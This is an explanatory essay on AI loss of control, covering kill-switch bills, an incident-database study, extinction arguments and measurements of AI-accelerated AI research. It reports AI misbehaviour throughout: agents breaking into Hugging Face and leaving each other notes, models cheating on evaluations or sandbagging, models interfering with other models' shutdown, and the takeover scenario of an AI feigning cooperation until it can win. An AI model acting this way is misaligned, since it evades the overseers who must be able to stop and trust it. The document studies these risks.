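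Recent results mostly concern the ability to break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, a model then in development, had performed well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out the highest risk level in its cybersecurity policy. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Breaking into computers could help a model steal computing power, but neither result shows that a model could then run for weeks without human help.

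Evaluations of this kind can overstate or understate a model's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it had tested tried to cheat, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Models can also do badly on purpose. In a 2024 demonstration that Perez cites, researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the model might have had a reason to fail.

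### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied whether people stop AI systems that are causing harm. Perez coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

The 80% includes systems that people could have switched off. The study did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was over as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records this as "no stop". In 340 of the 972 "no stop" cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. Together with the 241 cases in which somebody or something did stop the system, this means that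 a usable stop existed in nearly half of all the incidents.

People do not always use an emergency stop, even when it is beside them. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked emergency button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

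In the other 632 cases, a way to stop the system was possible, but nobody had set one up. Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 of them, again 80%, and as technical in 126. A typical legal gap involved COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Its racial skew was well documented, but no institution had the job of suspending it. The 506 cases are 42% of all the incidents, so legal or institutional gaps explain fewer than half.

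The legal share also falls sharply as systems become more autonomous, from 87% for systems that were not agents to 58% for those that assisted a human decision and 14% for agents. There were only 35 agent cases in which nobody had put a stop in place, and 30 of them lacked the technology: 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. The study's main finding about law therefore has little bearing on the software agents in this dispute.

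Perez found only two cases of a system resisting interruption, and neither is a clear example of a system trying to avoid being switched off. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and decided the hard cases personally. The models agreed about what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

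kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For feasibility, kappa was 0.32. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, and that the models' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Separating legal from technical gaps takes even finer judgment, and Perez has no agreement figure for it. The split also depends heavily on a rule that counted deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps, even though platforms cannot reliably screen them out. Perez acknowledges that others might classify many of these cases as technical.

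Agreement between the models did not guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents, mostly difficult ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The database contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that someone quietly switched off in time. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how often harmful systems go unstopped.

### The kill-switch proposals

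Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. Of those, only the EU's, South Korea's and Vietnam's provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The EU requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to use it. The United States has no federal law on stopping AI, and the June order to Anthropic was an export-control measure.

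In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down a model, its training and any modified versions under their control. They would also have had to set out in advance when they would do this and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), he was concerned about stifling innovation and thought the smaller models the bill exempted could be dangerous.

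In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and suspend dangerous kinds of use. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order anything from slowing a model down to shutting it off. A company could ask for the order to be reconsidered, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records as evidence. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

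Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the developer would control. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Rand Paul, another Republican, refused, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

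Two days later Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. His executive order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The panel's report proposes requiring developers of large models to show that they can shut them down. The state itself could order a shutdown when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not" contain it, as Saxena puts it in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

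UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect at once, but that the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

None of this is law yet. Newsom wanted legislators to act before he left office, but the legislative expert Chris Micheli says in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that a special session in December is unlikely. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for the new laws. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

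### Objections and replies

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly opposed SB 1047. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, summarises their objections as a threat to innovation and "technically infeasible requirements". The bill's shutdown duty looks feasible for models that a developer runs itself, since Anthropic withdrew two in June 2026. It would not be feasible for models whose weights have been published, but the duty covered only the models and versions that a developer controlled. On innovation, one supporter of the House bill argues that companies able to shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets.

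Paul objected that Congress did not understand the technology well enough to impose such a broad rule. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay. He also admitted that his bill was imperfect, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The House bill partly addresses Paul's objection by covering only the largest developers. But shutting down one of those developers' models would still disable the doctors' software if it relied on that model.

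TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about continuity for businesses. The House bill's milder measures and California's "least restrictive" rule would both limit the disruption, but hospitals and utilities would still need a way to work without the model.

A kill switch could itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this view to its extreme. Perez offers more modest evidence that a stop command can be misused, describing an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Any system that obeys a stop command therefore has to check who sent it. Perez recommends doing this outside the agent, so that the agent cannot decide whether the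 command is valid.

Who should have the power to shut a system down is harder to settle. Kennedy's bill would leave that power with developers, who know their models best but lose money when they turn them off. Governments can misjudge the danger or abuse the power. The Commerce Department gave no specific national-security finding for its June order, and Anthropic argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known. But Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. California's provision for court review is an attempt to create such a process. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to it than Congress overriding it.

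To order a shutdown, officials also need to know who runs the system. While OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, neither company knew whose they were, so no official could have told OpenAI to stop them. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its own side. The emergency power in the House bill would have come even later, because it begins only after a serious incident has occurred.

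The remaining objection is that a system capable of resisting would disable the switch. Wiblin says that California's plan would require switches that a company's own AI systems cannot compromise. That is the right aim, but engineers would still have to work out how to achieve it. One proposal is to build the control into the processors, so that they stop unless a regulator or manufacturer regularly renews their permission to run. To keep running, an agent would then have to obtain or forge a renewal, not just block a stop command. The control could also stop copies of openly released models if they ran on such chips. Neither the House bill nor SB 1047 expressly requires such controls, and processors already in use without them would be unaffected.

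## Could loss of control end in human extinction?

A system that nobody could switch off would not necessarily kill anyone. The argument that loss of control could end in extinction has several steps, and critics differ over which one fails:

1. AI systems come to surpass people at most tasks, including research, persuasion and strategy.
2. Their goals differ from what people want.
3. They gain power in pursuit of those goals.
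4. People cannot take the power back.
5. The systems use it in ways that leave nobody alive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case for all five in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, who helped to pose the shutdown problem in 2015, runs it. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die, but they give no date.

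Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to differ from what its developers intended because developers do not choose those goals directly. Training strengthens whatever inside the model produced high scores, and that may have matched the developers' wishes only under training conditions. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. Once people had laboratories, they invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Similarly, a system could behave well while it has few options and pursue something nobody asked for once it has more.

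Whatever its goals, such a system would have reason to gather resources and stay switched on, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If it understood its situation, it would also have reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how it would win, but they think the outcome is predictable, just as a beginner playing a top chess program can safely expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

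Much of their pessimism comes from the lack of a second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but AI developers can study failures only in systems too weak to take over. Their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Good behaviour in the weaker systems is limited evidence of how the stronger one will behave, because the weaker systems never had the option of taking over.

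The system could cause human extinction without hating anyone. If it covered the planet with factories and power stations for its own purposes, people could be left without farmland or a climate they could survive in. It might also kill people before then, because anyone who had built one superintelligence could build a rival.

### Where more moderate proponents stop

Many people who worry about loss of control do not think extinction is the likely result. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. But Wang strongly believes a good outcome is possible if the whole industry changes course.

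OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay whose author speaks in a personal capacity, describes how people could lose control without an AI takeover. If a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, and human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing. If that happens across the economy, people lose their economic influence and then their political influence. The author thinks nobody knows what would happen next. People might live very well on the wealth the machines create, or they might become steadily less relevant.

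This version doesn't require AI to have hidden goals or resist shutdown, because people give up control voluntarily. If the loss were severe and permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably. Evidence that AI is unlikely to kill everyone therefore counts much more against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than against this essay's.

### Is intelligence a quantity?

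The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the first step of the extinction argument is wrong. In an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, he objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that people can extrapolate from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A critic in Persuasion similarly compares intelligence to beauty, and adds that passing the bar exam does not make a machine competent to practise law.

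Alexander replied in October 2026 that the argument depends only on an everyday comparison of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and if later models keep improving, one of them will eventually surpass people. Alexander cites a joke paper from 2017, which argued in Pinker's style that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake is much longer than a person but much lower, so it is unclear which is larger, whereas a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

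Alexander also notes that Pinker guessed in a 2022 debate that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two on a table, but GPT-4 could do them. Alexander concedes that progress will level off at some point, but argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect that point to be just below human ability.

Alexander also cites statistical evidence for this. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering, so a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at the others.

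This convincingly answers the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to machines, but it is less convincing as support for the claim that intelligence leads to power. Benchmarks measure skills that people have found a way to test, and nobody has a benchmark for running a secret operation against determined opponents for a year. Such skills may improve along with the rest or lag well behind.

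Pinker's point about experiments also holds despite the statistics. A system can prove a theorem without a laboratory, but it can't work out from text alone exactly how a new pathogen would spread. It would have to run experiments, which take time and may alert people. That makes a sudden takeover harder, though less so for a system with many human helpers or control of automated laboratories.

### Where would the bad goals come from?

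Yudkowsky and Soares say that training produces goals in AI systems and that developers cannot yet control which ones it produces. The critic in Persuasion calls it preposterous that AI systems would spontaneously grow their own goals and then decide that humanity was a nuisance, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that goals appear spontaneously.

Anthropic's experiment in training a model where cheating was rewarded gives this some support, because the resulting misbehaviour spread to new situations. But agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to get something small, such as the answer to a test question, and showed no sign of plans that extended beyond the task. Getting from these incidents to a system with a goal incompatible with human survival requires assuming that unwanted goals will become broader and longer-lasting as models become more capable. That is plausible because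 companies are training models for longer projects, but they are also trying to train out the misbehaviour.

### Institutions and the speed of adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, people deciding to use those products, and use spreading through society. A breakthrough in methods can be sudden, but the later stages move only as fast as people reorganise their work.

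Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require caution anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent, and they warn that drastic measures against it could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

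The figures are old, and the two have since put more weight on rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. They want society to work harder on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and to rely less on alignment alone.

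There are two good replies to the argument from slow adoption. First, it applies to organisations that decide whether to use AI, but AI agents can also break into the systems of organisations that never adopted them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Second, AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone. A hospital that takes ten years to approve a new tool doesn't slow down a laboratory where AI already writes most of the code. Capabilities could therefore grow very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

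The argument is much stronger about the physical world. To operate without people, an AI system would need power stations, chip factories, mines and machines to maintain them all. People run nearly all of these today, and even a very capable system could not replace them quickly. The essay on OpenAI's website suggests how that protection could weaken, as competition pushes companies to automate more of this work. But that would take time, and people could see it happening.

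### Three routes to extinction

Most people who argue that loss of control could end in extinction say little about how everyone would die. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American institute best known for its work on national security, tried to fill this gap. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by finding one. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. For each, they asked whether it could kill everyone and what an AI system would need to bring it about.

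ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers found extinction extremely difficult to cause but could not rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The researchers concluded that a single nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, many of them in remote places that the pathogen would have to reach separately. Ruining the climate would mean releasing huge quantities of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the factories needed to make them would be hard to hide.

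According to the study, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of important physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. The Sociable reports that the researchers thought AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems, and let it make decisions.

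The most reassuring finding is that an AI system would need to survive without human maintenance. A system that killed everyone before robots could run its electricity supply would lose power, so a system whose goals required it to keep running would have to wait until they could. This is consistent with the argument from slow adoption, and robots becoming able to do that work would be a warning sign.

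Yudkowsky and Soares would object that RAND considered only weapons that people already understand, while a superintelligence could find others. This may be true, but no study could refute it, so it is weak evidence. A better objection is that the study looks for a deliberate attempt to kill everyone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, people could die as a side effect, years after a system had taken control of industry, when nobody would be able to rebuild. The 800,000 survivors in the pathogen example might recover in a world without a hostile superintelligence, but not necessarily if one were still running.

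AI could also help protect people. The critic in Persuasion suggests that the usual warnings sound much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity", since a system that could design a virus could also design a vaccine. This argument is strong when applied to misuse by people, where both sides have AI tools, but weaker when applied to loss of control, because it depends on people still directing the systems that design the vaccines. Someone would also have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines, which is the kind of work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to remain slow.

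### Would AI systems keep each other in check?

Some optimists expect very fast progress and still dismiss extinction. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Liron Shapira, the podcast host Prakash Narayanan predicted that AI would be improving itself within a year and put the chance of doom at "literally zero". He argued that no single system can take control of the future, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. His estimate depends partly on what counts as doom, because he also gave a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon.

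Competition between AI systems would make it harder for one of them to seize everything, but people could still lose control. In *The Silent Consensus*, market competition itself pushes people out. Separate AI systems also don't always act as rivals. The agents in the Hugging Face incident left each other notes, and in several experiments models interfered with the shutdown of other models.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

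Nearly every reply so far is more reassuring if there is plenty of time, because institutions can adapt, researchers can learn from weaker systems, and people can notice when robots start to run power stations. The extinction argument is therefore much stronger if capabilities could jump within months. Most people who expect such a jump think it would come from recursive self-improvement.

A simple model shows what that would take. Suppose the next generation of AI takes one year to build, and each later generation takes a fraction f of the time that the one before it took. The time needed for all of them together is:

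Total time = 1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f) years

If f is 0.9, an unlimited number of generations fits into ten years, and if f is 0.5, it fits into two. If improvements become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them get better, f is 1 and a new generation arrives every year. In practice, chip shortages or the time experiments take would end the series after a limited number of generations. Real processes nearly always level off, as the critic in Persuasion rightly says, but they can level off far above human ability. Whether each gain in speed leads to another therefore matters more than whether AI helps researchers at all.

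The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 of its staff. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

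METR's main public measurement is the growth of a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Nobody knows how much real-world ability a point on the index represents, so the faster rise doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable.

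The estimate also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

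It is even less certain how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. On that estimate, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025. Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The scores of reasoning models have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models.

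Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and has good reason to distrust such estimates. In an early-2025 trial, it found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought developers probably worked faster with AI, but its data were too weak to measure the speedup.

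Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this would mean each researcher was more than twice as productive, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would risk showing other developers how to go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

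Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company in its October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It had surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed.

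DeepMind's numbers are closer to METR's than the two headlines suggest. Its index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterwards. This 1.3-fold speed-up is at the bottom of METR's plausible range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but DeepMind had only about six months of data since April, so the result does not rule out a modest speed-up. The new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater investment and computing power.

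Then on 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave this judgement in an interview and offered no measurement. He did not explain how DeepMind used the technique, and also credited investments from six or seven months earlier, as Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports. His remark may not contradict the October report, because both describe AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Others reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that builds its successor without people, which neither DeepMind nor Anthropic has reported.

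Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. One measured doubling is not enough to show whether that extrapolation is right, because f cannot be calculated from it, and the pace could double once and then stay there.

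Research with no clear right answer may be the biggest obstacle to automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks that are easy to check and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If humans still have to choose good research questions, that will limit the pace of research however quickly AI writes the code. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

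### Evidence and extrapolation

The premise that AI will surpass people at most tasks has the best support. AI already outperforms people at a growing number of tasks whose results are easy to check, and forecasts that it would soon stop improving have a poor record. Accepting the premise still requires extrapolating from those tasks to open-ended ones, and from there to strategy against human opponents.

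There is good evidence, on a small scale, that AI systems' goals can differ from what their developers intended. Training has repeatedly produced behaviour that developers did not want, but nobody has found a deployed model with a lasting goal of its own that is incompatible with human welfare. Agents have also taken access that nobody gave them, which is a modest form of gaining power, but they have not held on to it against people trying to remove them.

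The claim that people could not recover control is almost entirely extrapolation, and the record so far points against it, since people regained control in every known incident. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that we should expect this until a system is capable of winning. They may be right, but then the record can't support their view either. There is also no direct evidence that powerlessness would lead to extinction. RAND's analysis suggests that causing extinction is harder than it sounds if a system has to act quickly, but it offers much less evidence about one that has already taken control and has plenty of time.

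Researchers have measured a real acceleration in work on well-specified tasks at one company, and AI is probably the main cause. But on the day METR published its assessment of that acceleration, it also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A runaway would require the acceleration to keep causing further acceleration. If METR repeated its assessment in a year and found that the pace had doubled again, with AI doing more of the open-ended work, there would be much more reason to expect a runaway.

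## Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

Much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving comes from the companies that sell it, and critics suspect those companies of exaggerating the danger. Some say the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that hold back competitors, while others say they want publicity. Several academics argue that talk of extinction makes the product seem more impressive and draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

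These accusations require different evidence. Evidence of regulatory capture would come from the rules that companies ask for, and evidence of publicity-seeking from the timing of their alarming announcements. If the warnings distract people, a sign would be that governments neglect the harms the warnings leave out.

### Who would gain from the rules?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has pressed the capture charge hardest. In May 2025 he said on the All-In podcast that job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He complained that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence. But he cited an exaggerated version of one prediction, that 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,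 believes that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

The quarrel escalated in October 2025, after Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the industry was growing powerful systems it did not fully understand. Sacks accused Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology.

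By August 2026 Sacks and Amodei were arguing about whether an outside body should test models before release. Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China take the lead. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

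These exemptions matter because safety rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose that complying with a rule costs any company $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would pay about 0.03% of that, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 20%. If the rule exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing, but a company just above the threshold would pay about 4%. The heaviest burden relative to revenue would then fall on companies that had just grown large enough to compete with the biggest ones.

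The main rules Anthropic has asked for would also apply to Anthropic. In June 2026 it called for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would also put evaluators inside companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would be unlikely to ask for a speed limit on the leading companies.

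Some of its other requests would protect its business more directly. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model, and restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Both would hinder competitors. Anthropic also didn't sign an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, although it says it has never advocated banning them, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. Amodei justifies these positions by the danger of authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI. We would expect the same requests from someone who believed this and from someone protecting market share, so they don't show whether Anthropic is exaggerating the danger.

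The claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to win regulation that favors them fits the rest of the industry poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to be able to shut them down. Companies might oppose a state law because they hope for a milder federal one, but then they are trying to avoid regulation, and frightening legislators would make that harder.

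Yann LeCun has made the capture charge in the past, but his criticism in an October 2026 interview with Fortune was different. Constantin reports that he called Amodei "deluded" and said followers of effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of effort into AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" inside the labs. A deluded person believes what he says, so this newer accusation is about judgement, and evidence of sincerity doesn't answer it. LeCun has a commercial interest too, because he runs his own AI company, AMI Labs.

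### The calls for a slowdown

In summer 2026, AI companies began asking for something that would apparently cost them money, which tested the charge of regulatory capture. In early June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models. Axios noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal.

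On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. A copy of the first day's list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

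Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a more capable group of badly aligned agents might do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and researchers would have learned little from them. He wrote that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

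His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

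Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward". Musk then qualified his support, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would make deployed models safer but would not address the risk from models inside the companies, which were the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

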